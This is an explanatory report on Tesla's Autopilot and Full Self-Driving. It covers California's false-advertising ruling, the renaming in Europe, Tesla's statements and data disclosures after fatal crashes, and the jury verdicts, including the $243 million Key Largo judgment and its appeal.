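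Tesla answered the DMV's complaints in December 2023. It argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had given "implicit approval" by never objecting. It also argued that the state's advertising rules violated its right to free speech. The first argument has no bearing on whether the names were accurate. According to WardsAuto, Tesla also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational" rather than deceptive, which comes close to conceding that the name described a goal.

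In June 2024, administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case. Her decision did not address whether the DMV's allegations were true (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

### What California ordered, and what Tesla changed

The hearing took place in July 2025, and the judge proposed a decision on 20 November. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" belongs to "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading buyers with deliberately ambiguous words. The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The difference is reasonable because "Autopilot" has an innocent meaning in aviation.

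According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days each. On 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's findings on both names but reduced the penalty. It permanently shelved the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so the decision did not threaten to close Tesla's Californian factory. It gave Tesla 60 days to act on the word "autopilot" and would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days if it did not. Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that Tesla had 90 days to act, and other outlets repeated that figure.

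The DMV did not order Tesla to change FSD's name again. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the department accepted that the new wording made the need for supervision clear.

On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had complied. The department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so neither licence would be suspended. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) says Tesla rebranded Autopilot as "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", but that was always the name of Autopilot's speed control, the part Tesla kept on new cars.

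At about the same time, in February, Tesla stopped selling FSD as a one-time purchase, then priced at $8,000, and left only the monthly subscription. Electrek sees this as a way for Tesla to distance itself from its old promise that cars bought with FSD would eventually drive unsupervised. A subscriber pays for what the software does this month and can cancel if it disappoints, whereas earlier buyers had paid thousands of dollars for abilities that Tesla expected to deliver later.

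The remedy was narrower than the one the DMV had first described. In 2022, a spokesperson said the department would ask Tesla to better educate drivers about what the features could do and to warn them about the limits. The department's announcements in 2025 and 2026 mention only marketing terms. People who already owned a Tesla with Autopilot learned nothing new from the decision unless they followed the news.

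### Proof of confusion

Tesla made the required changes but still sued to reverse the DMV's order. Its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, is case 26STCP00629 in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. ArcaMax reports that the company hopes to regain the right to use "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving capability". The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

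Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel. This is a real gap in the evidence. Manuals, web pages, emails and depositions can show what Tesla said, when it said it and, in the case of the video, what it knew at the time, but not what buyers believed. An owner might have ignored the name, read the warnings and driven carefully for years.

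A regulator may not need evidence that customers were confused. Under the 2022 law, the test is what a reasonable person would believe, which a judge can assess from the wording. But the DMV filed its complaints seven weeks before that law existed and relied on older advertising rules, so the court will have to decide how much evidence of confusion those rules require.

A polling expert Tesla hired for the hearing found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about the systems' abilities because of their names, according to Electrek. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla in this dispute, and "partly confused" could mean anything from being unsure about stop signs to believing the driver can sleep. Still, a survey commissioned to help Tesla is unlikely to exaggerate the problem. The survey also suggests that most buyers were not confused, so the names alone can't explain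 every driver who stopped watching the road.

### A new name in Europe

European governments had more influence over the name because Tesla needs their approval before it can offer FSD. The Dutch authority let Tesla keep "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" when it approved the system in April 2026. Germany pushed for a further change. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the name misleading, and late on 8 October 2026 Tesla changed it to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026).

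In return, Germany promised to support a quick approval across the EU, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026). That support is valuable to Tesla because the vote has a 65% population threshold, and Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's people, more than half of what opponents would need to block approval. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (Moon, 2026) also links the new name to Tesla's effort to win approval in more countries.

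The EU committee had still not voted by early December. German owners cannot use the system under any name until the EU or Germany approves it.

"Assisted Driving" describes a Level 2 system accurately and resembles the other carmakers' names that NHTSA had contrasted with "Autopilot". But the new name is not evidence of safer software, and Schock reports no confirmed change to the system when Tesla renamed it. Lambert notes that Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

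## What Tesla said and disclosed after crashes

After fatal crashes, Tesla has typically expressed sympathy, cited its safety statistics and pointed to the driver or to something outside the car. Much of what it said was true. But Tesla usually had the data first and chose which parts to publish, so its early accounts left out facts that investigators reported months later.

### Three kinds of reply

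The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, which sorts an organisation's replies to a crisis by how much responsibility it accepts. The main groups are:

- **Deny:** the organisation says there is no crisis, attacks its accuser or blames an outsider.
- **Diminish:** it plays down the damage or its own control over what happened.
- **Rebuild:** it compensates the victims, or apologises and takes full responsibility.

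Companies can express sympathy for the victims in any response, because doing so doesn't admit fault. They also like to remind people of their good record. Coombs, in *Crisis Management and Communications*, ranks 13 replies from attacking the accuser to a full apology, and advises organisations to accept more responsibility as the public blames them more. The public blames an organisation more for a second, similar crisis than for the first. By that reasoning, Tesla could reasonably have treated the Williston crash in 2016 as an accident, but should have accepted more responsibility after the Mountain View crash in 2018.

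The theory is about protecting reputations, so how it classifies a reply doesn't show whether the reply is true. Denial is the right answer to a false accusation, but it is riskier when an official body may later disagree. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) examined that situation.

| Date | Crash | Main points of Tesla's reply | Category |
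|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2016 | Williston | The circumstances were "extremely rare"; Autopilot is safer than manual driving | Diminish |
| 6 July 2016 | Williston | A truck caused the crash; the press misled readers | Deny |
| 27 March 2018 | Mountain View | A missing crash cushion made the impact worse | Diminish |
| 30 March 2018 | Mountain View | The driver had warnings earlier in the trip and took no action | Deny |
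| 10–12 April 2018 | Mountain View | Only the driver's inattention can explain the crash; the NTSB wants headlines | Deny |
| 22 June 2026 | Katy | The driver pressed the accelerator all the way down | Deny |

Some of these replies could go in another category. Blaming a broken barrier might count as denial, for example, but Tesla cited the barrier to explain why the crash was so severe, not why the car left its lane. None of the six replies belongs under "rebuild".

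### Fifty-four days of silence about Williston

Tesla first spoke publicly about the Williston death on 30 June 2016, in a blog post that WRAL TechWire reproduced. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It added that if the car had hit the front or rear of the trailer instead, its crash protection would probably have prevented serious injury. The Delray Beach driver died in almost the same way in 2019, so the circumstances were less rare than Tesla had suggested.

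In the post, Tesla did remind owners that Autopilot was still in a public beta phase and that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. It also said the car made "frequent checks" for hands, but didn't mention that the driver who died had gone nearly six minutes between alerts with no hands detected. That detail would have warned other owners not to rely on the alerts.

Tesla called this the "first known fatality" with Autopilot on. A Tesla driver had already died in Handan, China, that January, but Tesla said the car was too damaged for it to learn whether Autopilot had been on. Chinese media later reported that Tesla had acknowledged it was.

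The public waited 54 days for news of Williston, and in that time Tesla and Musk sold shares. The dates below come from Tesla's own account, which Fortune (2016) printed in full, and from the law firm Farrell Fritz's *Why is the SEC Investigating Tesla Motors?*

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The crash |
| 10 May | Tesla files its quarterly report without mentioning the crash |
| 16 May | Tesla tells NHTSA about the death |
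| 18 May | A Tesla investigator retrieves the car's full logs in Florida; Tesla files a preliminary prospectus for a share sale |
| 20 May | Tesla files the price of the shares, again without mentioning the crash |
| Last week of May | Tesla finishes reviewing the logs |
| 28 June | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 30 June | NHTSA and Tesla tell the public |

Tesla said in its blog post that it had informed NHTSA "immediately after" the crash, but by its own later account, it took nine days to do so. NHTSA then did not disclose the crash for another six weeks, so Tesla was not solely responsible for the delay. Even the NTSB learned of the circumstances only through NHTSA's inquiry.

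*Elon Musk Says Autopilot Death ‘Not Material’ to Tesla Shareholders* (Loomis and Task, 2016) accused Tesla and Musk of selling more than $2 billion of stock without disclosing the death, which it called a "very material fact". Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Musk replied by email that the death was "not material to the value of Tesla". Fortune's *Tesla Confirms It Knew About Fatal Crash Before $2 Billion Stock Offering* (2016) then reported that the company had known of the crash before the sale.

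Part of the argument was about Tesla's quarterly report of 10 May. A follow-up article by Fortune (2016) said that Tesla had warned investors there that a fatal Autopilot crash would be material. Tesla objected that the passage was about product liability claims, and that nobody had brought one over the Williston crash. Tesla was right about the wording, but such claims usually start with a death, and the driver's family had hired a personal injury firm by July, according to another article in Fortune (2016).

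Tesla also argued that its share price showed the news was immaterial. The shares fell from $212 to $206 on the morning after the announcement, then closed above $216. One day's closing price is weak evidence, because other news also moves shares and investors heard about the death alongside Tesla's claim that Autopilot was safer than manual driving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, looked into the matter.

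Musk's emails were more combative than the blog post. He told the reporters to "do the bloody math" and claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year. He seems to have compared Tesla's figure of 130 million Autopilot miles per death with the worldwide average it cited of 60 million, so his estimate also rested on a single death.

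In the space of a week, Tesla went from describing a rare accident to blaming the truck and attacking the magazine. Its formal reply called a crash on Autopilot a "statistical inevitability" and said this one "was the result of" a truck crossing the highway. Tesla found no evidence that Autopilot had failed to operate as designed. NHTSA agreed in January 2017, but the NTSB later found that the design itself had contributed to the crash.

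### The driver's hands and the broken barrier

Tesla responded much faster to the Mountain View crash. It published its first post on 27 March 2018, four days after the crash and before anyone had recovered the car's logs, Electrek reported. Tesla offered its "deepest sympathies" and attributed the crash's severity to the missing or crushed safety barrier, according to KTVU's *Tesla points finger at missing highway barrier on U.S. Highway 101*. The NTSB later agreed that the barrier's condition had made the driver's injuries worse.

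Tesla also wrote that owners had driven that stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla claims missing safety barrier played role in deadly crash*. The figure is weak evidence of safety because it includes any trips on which the driver had to correct the steering, as this driver apparently had at the same spot. One death per 85,000 trips past a single junction would also be a very high rate, although it would be unfair to judge Autopilot by the one junction where someone died.

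Tesla said it would share no more details until it had finished investigating, out of respect for the family's privacy. Three days later, late on a Friday, it published a second post. In the main passage, quoted by Electrek, Tesla said that Autopilot had been on and that the car had given the driver several visual warnings and an audible one earlier in the trip. It said the car had not detected his hands in the last six seconds before the crash, and that he had taken no action despite having about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view.

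Each of these statements fits the data that the NTSB published that June. But the last alert came more than 15 minutes before the crash, so it was unrelated to those six seconds. The car had also detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute. Above all, Tesla didn't say that Autopilot had steered towards the barrier and then accelerated. Someone who read only the post could easily have thought that the driver had ignored alarms while his car stayed in its lane.

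The post also said that Tesla's cars with Autopilot hardware had one death per 320 million miles, compared with one per 86 million for all US vehicles. The Tesla figure covers all driving in those cars, whether or not Autopilot was on. In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, Smith (2018) roughly checked the claim against federal records, which listed 14 deaths in crashes involving Teslas in 2016. Assuming Teslas covered two billion US miles that year, he got about one death per 150 million miles. His figure includes older Teslas without the hardware, so it can't disprove Tesla's claim, but it gives a reason to ask for the underlying data.

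On 10 April, after the driver's family had said publicly that he had complained about Autopilot, Tesla went further and used the complaint against him. It said he had told his family that Autopilot was unreliable "in that exact location" and had turned it on there anyway. According to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), the company said "the only way" the crash could have happened was if he wasn't paying attention. It also denied moral and legal liability, arguing that liability rests on a broken promise "and there was none here".

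The crash probably required both inattention and the steering error. The National's *Tesla criticised over blaming driver again for latest crash* reported that safety advocates and experts on autonomous vehicles criticised Tesla for again blaming a driver. Smith pointed out that Tesla's reasoning would apply equally if the car had killed a pedestrian, who had agreed to nothing. He compared driver assistance with early airbags, which protected average-sized men but endangered children and lighter adults. Responsible carmakers redesigned those airbags instead of arguing that they were better than none.

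### The break with the NTSB

Tesla was a "party" to the Mountain View investigation, which meant it supplied technical staff and information in exchange for being able to take part. Parties sign an agreement not to release investigative information themselves. On 1 April an NTSB spokesman said the agency was "unhappy" with Tesla's disclosures. Musk replied on Twitter the next day that Tesla "releases critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will", and that doing otherwise would be unsafe.

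The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Musk on 6 April to explain the rules again and warn that the agency typically removes parties that break them, according to his letter to Musk, published by the NTSB (2018). Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Four days later, Tesla released the statement blaming the driver without notifying the NTSB, and on 11 April Sumwalt phoned again to say that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation.

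Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the NTSB's investigation of a fatal Model X crash. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that it did so to pre-empt its removal. The company said it believed in transparency and could not accept an agreement that "prevents public release of information for over a year". On 12 April it accused the NTSB of caring more about "press headlines" than safety and of leaking partial information in breach of its own rules. It also called the agency an advisory board and said it would complain to Congress, according to Fortune (2018).

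Sumwalt objected that Tesla's statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. The NTSB said in its press release, which Torque News reprinted, that such statements often lead to "incorrect assumptions about the probable cause". The 30 March post is a good example of this danger.

Tesla had a point about speed. The NTSB did not announce a probable cause until February 2020, almost two years after the crash, and owners shouldn't have to wait that long to hear about a dangerous fault. But the NTSB published the main data in its preliminary report after only 11 weeks. The urgent news for owners was that Autopilot could mistake the space beside an exit lane for a lane and speed up in it. Tesla published the facts about the driver but left that out, so its disclosures did more for its defence than for other drivers' safety. Musk's "always will" is also hard to reconcile with the 54 days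 Tesla took to publicly disclose the Williston crash.

The split between Tesla and the NTSB was less complete than the statements suggested. Tesla promised to keep giving the agency technical help, and Sumwalt's letter kept the company involved in two investigations, the one in Culver City and another into a battery fire in Lake Forest, California.

### What Tesla changed in its cars

Tesla also responded to crashes by changing Autopilot, and its record there is better than its statements suggest. After Williston, it shortened the intervals between hands-on-wheel alerts and made their timing depend partly on the type of road. In 2021 it began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers, and in the December 2023 recall it added more prominent alerts and stricter checks.

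These changes address a weakness that Tesla's public statements tended to omit, which was that the car let drivers stop watching the road. They were slow to arrive. The camera came three years after the Mountain View crash, and Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis even in the recall.

Companies have a legal reason to fix a product without admitting fault. US federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but a company's admission can be used against it. Coombs notes that lawyers may even try to present an expression of concern as an admission of guilt, although some states forbid this.

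When Tesla changes the car quietly, owners don't learn why. They may find more frequent alerts after an update a nuisance, but knowing that a man died after minutes without an effective warning would give them a reason to watch the road.

### Who sees the data

Tesla's control of telemetry gives it an advantage in any argument about a crash, though not a complete one. In the Williston and Mountain View crashes, damage stopped the cars from sending their full logs, and someone had to retrieve them from the wrecks. Data from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, later became the subject of a court dispute.

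The public sees only part of what Tesla reports to federal regulators about crashes. Under the Standing General Order, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold three things as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely does so. The public data still include the model, the rough time and place, and whether driver assistance was engaged. Readers often can't tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD, let alone what the system did.

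Tesla's main argument for confidentiality is that rivals could use the missing details to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. It made this argument in court in 2025, in the Washington Post's lawsuit against NHTSA for those details. The argument is plausible for a database that links hundreds of crashes to software versions, but less so for a sentence saying that a car on FSD ran a stop sign.

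In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly (Newsday, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). NHTSA said that Tesla had filed many reports several months after the crashes, although the order required them within one to five days. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Even unintentional delays can hinder an investigation, because skid marks, witnesses' memories and video recordings may be gone by the time an investigator hears of the crash.

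Journalists have found some cases by matching the redacted reports to local news. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the grass median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, killing its 68-year-old driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. But Tesla had told NHTSA that the driver-assistance system in the car, a 2021 Model Y, was "Verified Engaged", as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same kind of records.

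A crash counts as "engaged" if the driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the Vineland car might have steered itself off the road, or its driver might have grabbed the wheel and overcorrected. The public has no way to tell which happened, though Tesla probably does.

### Katy, where the first reports misled

At 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside.

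| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| After the crash | The driver, to police | He had been using the self-driving software |
| 22 June | NHTSA | It was opening a special crash investigation |
| 22 June | Tesla's press office | No immediate reply to reporters |
| Later on 22 June | Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI | The driver had overridden the system with the accelerator |
| 24 June | NTSB | It had opened its own investigation |
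| 15 July | NTSB | Vehicle data showed the accelerator at 100% and a speed above 70 mph |

The first reports of a Tesla crashing into a Texas home made the software look responsible. The Associated Press story in Newsday began by saying that a Tesla "using an automated driving feature" had slammed into a home, but said further down that the technology's role was unclear. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Local authorities passed on the claim that the system was on, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

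Elluswamy replied on X, Musk's social network, that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Like Tesla's replies in 2018, this was a denial that blamed the driver, but this one described the most important event. He posted it two days before the NTSB announced its investigation (TTNews, 2026), so Tesla probably had no party agreement to break. Tesla is now a party to that investigation.

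The local news site Covering Katy noted that the preliminary report matched what Tesla had already disclosed. Fortune (2026) fairly wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. Some coverage went further, such as The Next Web's claim that the NTSB had said the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The pedal data show that the accelerator was pressed to the floor, but not whether the driver pressed it on purpose, mistook it for the brake or was unconscious. By July he faced a manslaughter charge, and investigators were still examining why the car had accelerated, according to Notebookcheck. It is also unclear from the preliminary report whether FSD was still steering as the car approached the junction.

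A Model S crashed near Spring, Texas, on 17 April 2021, killing two men. Early reports said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) published its first findings within a month. InsideEVs reported that security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and that investigators who tested a similar car found that Autosteer was not available on that part of the road.

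Tesla had good reason to speak up about the Katy crash, because false blame can put people off a driver-assistance system. But its head of AI published the car's speed and pedal position within three days, while the fatal crash was still under investigation, which makes the company's silence about Vineland harder to defend. Publishing the same two facts about the Vineland car would help the public understand a good deal about that crash and would reveal very little to a competitor.

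## How courts and juries divided the blame

Jurors hear both sides and see evidence that never reaches the news, so their verdicts give some idea of how ordinary people judge an Autopilot crash once they know a lot about it. Two California juries cleared Tesla in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver 67%. Tesla has appealed the $243 million judgment.

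### Two wins in California

In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a woman whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on. She said the airbag had broken her jaw, and she sought more than $3 million. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself, and that the driver's distraction was to blame.

The second case, in Riverside County, concerned a Model 3 that left a highway at 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The driver died and his two passengers were badly hurt. The plaintiffs blamed a steering fault in Autopilot and asked for $400 million. Tesla replied that the driver had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023, on the fourth day of deliberations, the jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

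This jury cleared Tesla with nine votes, the fewest that can decide a civil case before a 12-person jury in California. That suggests the decision was difficult, despite the claim in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* that the jury "had no trouble" reaching it. The verdict concerned a manufacturing defect, which means that a particular car differs from what its maker intended, so it left open whether Autopilot's design lets drivers stop paying attention.

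### The driver at Key Largo

The Miami case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home from Boca Raton in a 2019 Model S. On Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph but left the automatic steering on. During a call with an airline, he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

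The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted that he had been driving badly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. At 62 mph, that is 11 seconds. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs. But he testified that he expected the car to avoid collisions and stop for a parked vehicle.

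A driver can accept that he is responsible and still take more risks because he thinks the car will catch his worst mistakes. A warning that only reminds him of his responsibility does not correct his belief about what the car will do.

Tesla had some notice of the problem from McGee's record. In three months of ownership he had 23 strikeouts, or Autopilot shutdowns for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

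After the trial, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. But the court's summary of the facts lists no alerts from 66 seconds before impact until the last 1.65 seconds, when Autopilot shut itself off. If both accounts are right, most of the warnings came more than a minute before the crash. Tesla's statement about Mountain View had also relied on alerts given well before the car hit the barrier.

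### Three alleged defects

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have:

- blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for;
- monitored drivers with a camera instead of a steering-wheel sensor;
- made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let a jury hear the design claims and a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. She ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective, but did not decide whether it was. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble learning the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen, Claims Journal reported. Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

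The argument about monitoring fits the facts best. The sensor detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla cites this as proof that he was in control, but he was also looking at the floor, so hand contact was the wrong thing to measure.

The argument that the car should have braked is weaker. The car detected the Tahoe, but Tesla says it did so in a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not apply the brakes. Tesla also says that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms. That risk was real, since NHTSA later investigated Teslas for braking without reason. The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that no Level 2 car in 2019 could have stopped at the sign by itself.

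Tesla defended its other choices as normal for the industry. It said that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 limited the feature to mapped roads, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. These figures support Tesla's defense of each choice separately, but they don't address NHTSA's 2024 criticism of the combination of weak driver checks and few limits on use.

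The hardest question was whether a different design would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. One expert thought that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. This theory is more concrete than the others because McGee had already struck out on that trip. With Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, he would have been steering by hand when the phone fell and might have left it on the floor, though no one can prove that he would have.

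### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot", data that engineers can turn into a video of what the car's systems detected. The plaintiffs began asking for such data in May 2023. Tesla told them that it had searched its servers and that the car had never sent a complete snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had "possessed the snapshot package on its servers all along", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

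The plaintiffs said someone at Tesla had tried to delete the data package and that the company had talked a police investigator out of requesting it. Tesla called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said it had searched its indexes for the car's identifiers and found no match.

The plaintiffs asked Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. In April 2025 she granted their motion for sanctions only in part, and the case went to a jury. Tesla says she found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. According to a summary by the law firm Singleton Schreiber, a Tesla software manager testified at the trial that the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but could not explain how.

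Electrek has reported that a court in another lawsuit called Tesla's claim that it could not locate test reports "not credible" and apparently a deliberate misrepresentation. That finding concerns different evidence and does not show that Tesla hid the Key Largo snapshot on purpose. Still, the Key Largo dispute shows the risk of relying on Tesla for crash data. The plaintiffs got the full record more than five years after the crash, and only because the car's computers had survived.

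### How 33% became $243 million

The jury first set the total compensation for the death and injuries, and Tesla owed 33% of it. The plaintiffs had already settled separately with McGee.

| | Jury's total (millions) | Tesla's share (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death, first award | $35.00 | $11.55 |
| Benavides Leon's death, second award | $24.00 | $7.92 |
| Angulo's injuries | $70.00 | $23.10 |
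| All compensation | $129.00 | $42.57 |
| Punitive damages | | $200.00 |
| Tesla's total | | $242.57 |

The jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone. The $329 million figure in early reports adds these damages to the full $129 million. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) is a corrected story with the lower figure.

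The 33% shows how these jurors divided responsibility better than the punitive award does, because the award also reflects how much it takes to punish a very large company. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that the company's net worth of about $77 billion came to $33.7 million for each day since the crash. The $200 million award equals about six days at that rate.

The jurors' reasons for awarding punitive damages are also unclear. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the damages were for covering up data. Tesla now uses her remark to argue for a new trial, because Judge Bloom had ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages. Cummings was not on the jury, so her impression is weak evidence of its reasons.

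Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla's share of the compensation was less than that, so the verdict exceeded the offer only because of the punitive award.

### Tesla's appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that he had never read the manual whose warnings the plaintiffs criticised, and that evidence about Musk, the missing data and other crashes had inflamed the jury. It also warned that such verdicts would discourage carmakers from introducing safety features. Such verdicts could equally encourage them to add better driver monitoring, and one verdict isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

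Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Her ruling means that the jury was entitled to reach its conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that another reasonable jury would have decided differently.

Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to a legal duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

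Tesla's best argument against punitive damages may rest on a Florida appeals court's 2025 decision in the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. The court barred the plaintiff from seeking punitive damages because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts generally have to follow state courts on state law. Before the trial, Bloom had said the Delray Beach case was different because it was at an earlier stage and apparently lacked similar evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla disputes that the evidence was different.

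Florida also normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award stands. If it is based only on Tesla's share, as Tesla and the three states argue, the limit is about $128 million. The table shows what Tesla would owe if the appeals court left the compensation unchanged.

| Result on punitive damages | Punitive damages (millions) | Tesla's total (millions) |
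|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200.00 | $242.57 |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $127.71 | $170.28 |
| Equal to Tesla's share, which it calls the constitutional limit | $42.57 | $85.14 |
| None | $0 | $42.57 |

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Even if that is right, a decision that changes only the punitive award would leave Tesla's 33% share of the blame intact, and Tesla could still owe compensation for that share.

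### Why the juries may have differed

The Miami jury's split resembles the NTSB's findings, which cited both driver inattention and a design that permitted it. The California verdicts don't necessarily contradict the Miami verdict, because those jurors considered different facts and legal questions.

The victims in Miami were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's warnings, whereas the Los Angeles plaintiff was the driver. The Miami jurors also heard about the missing data and about earlier crashes, though Judge Bloom told them to use the crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew. By then NHTSA had published its 2024 findings on Autopilot. With only three trials and so many differences between them, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

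Jurors' opinions of Musk could also matter. The judge in Miami dismissed one juror after Tesla's lawyers found a TikTok video of him making hostile comments about Musk, according to Singleton Schreiber. The dismissal doesn't show what the other jurors thought of Musk.

### When marketing counts as evidence

There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's 2016 self-driving video or heard Musk's claims. The jury could still consider some of Musk's statements because one of Florida's tests for a defect, as the law firm WSHB explains, is whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising can shape those expectations even if a particular driver never saw it. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said in his closing argument that the name "Autopilot" itself showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240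 million*.

Tesla says Bloom ruled that Musk's statements could not justify punitive damages because McGee had never heard them, so they had not caused the crash. The Riverside jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, which advertising can't reveal, and the judge there had excluded some of Musk's statements.

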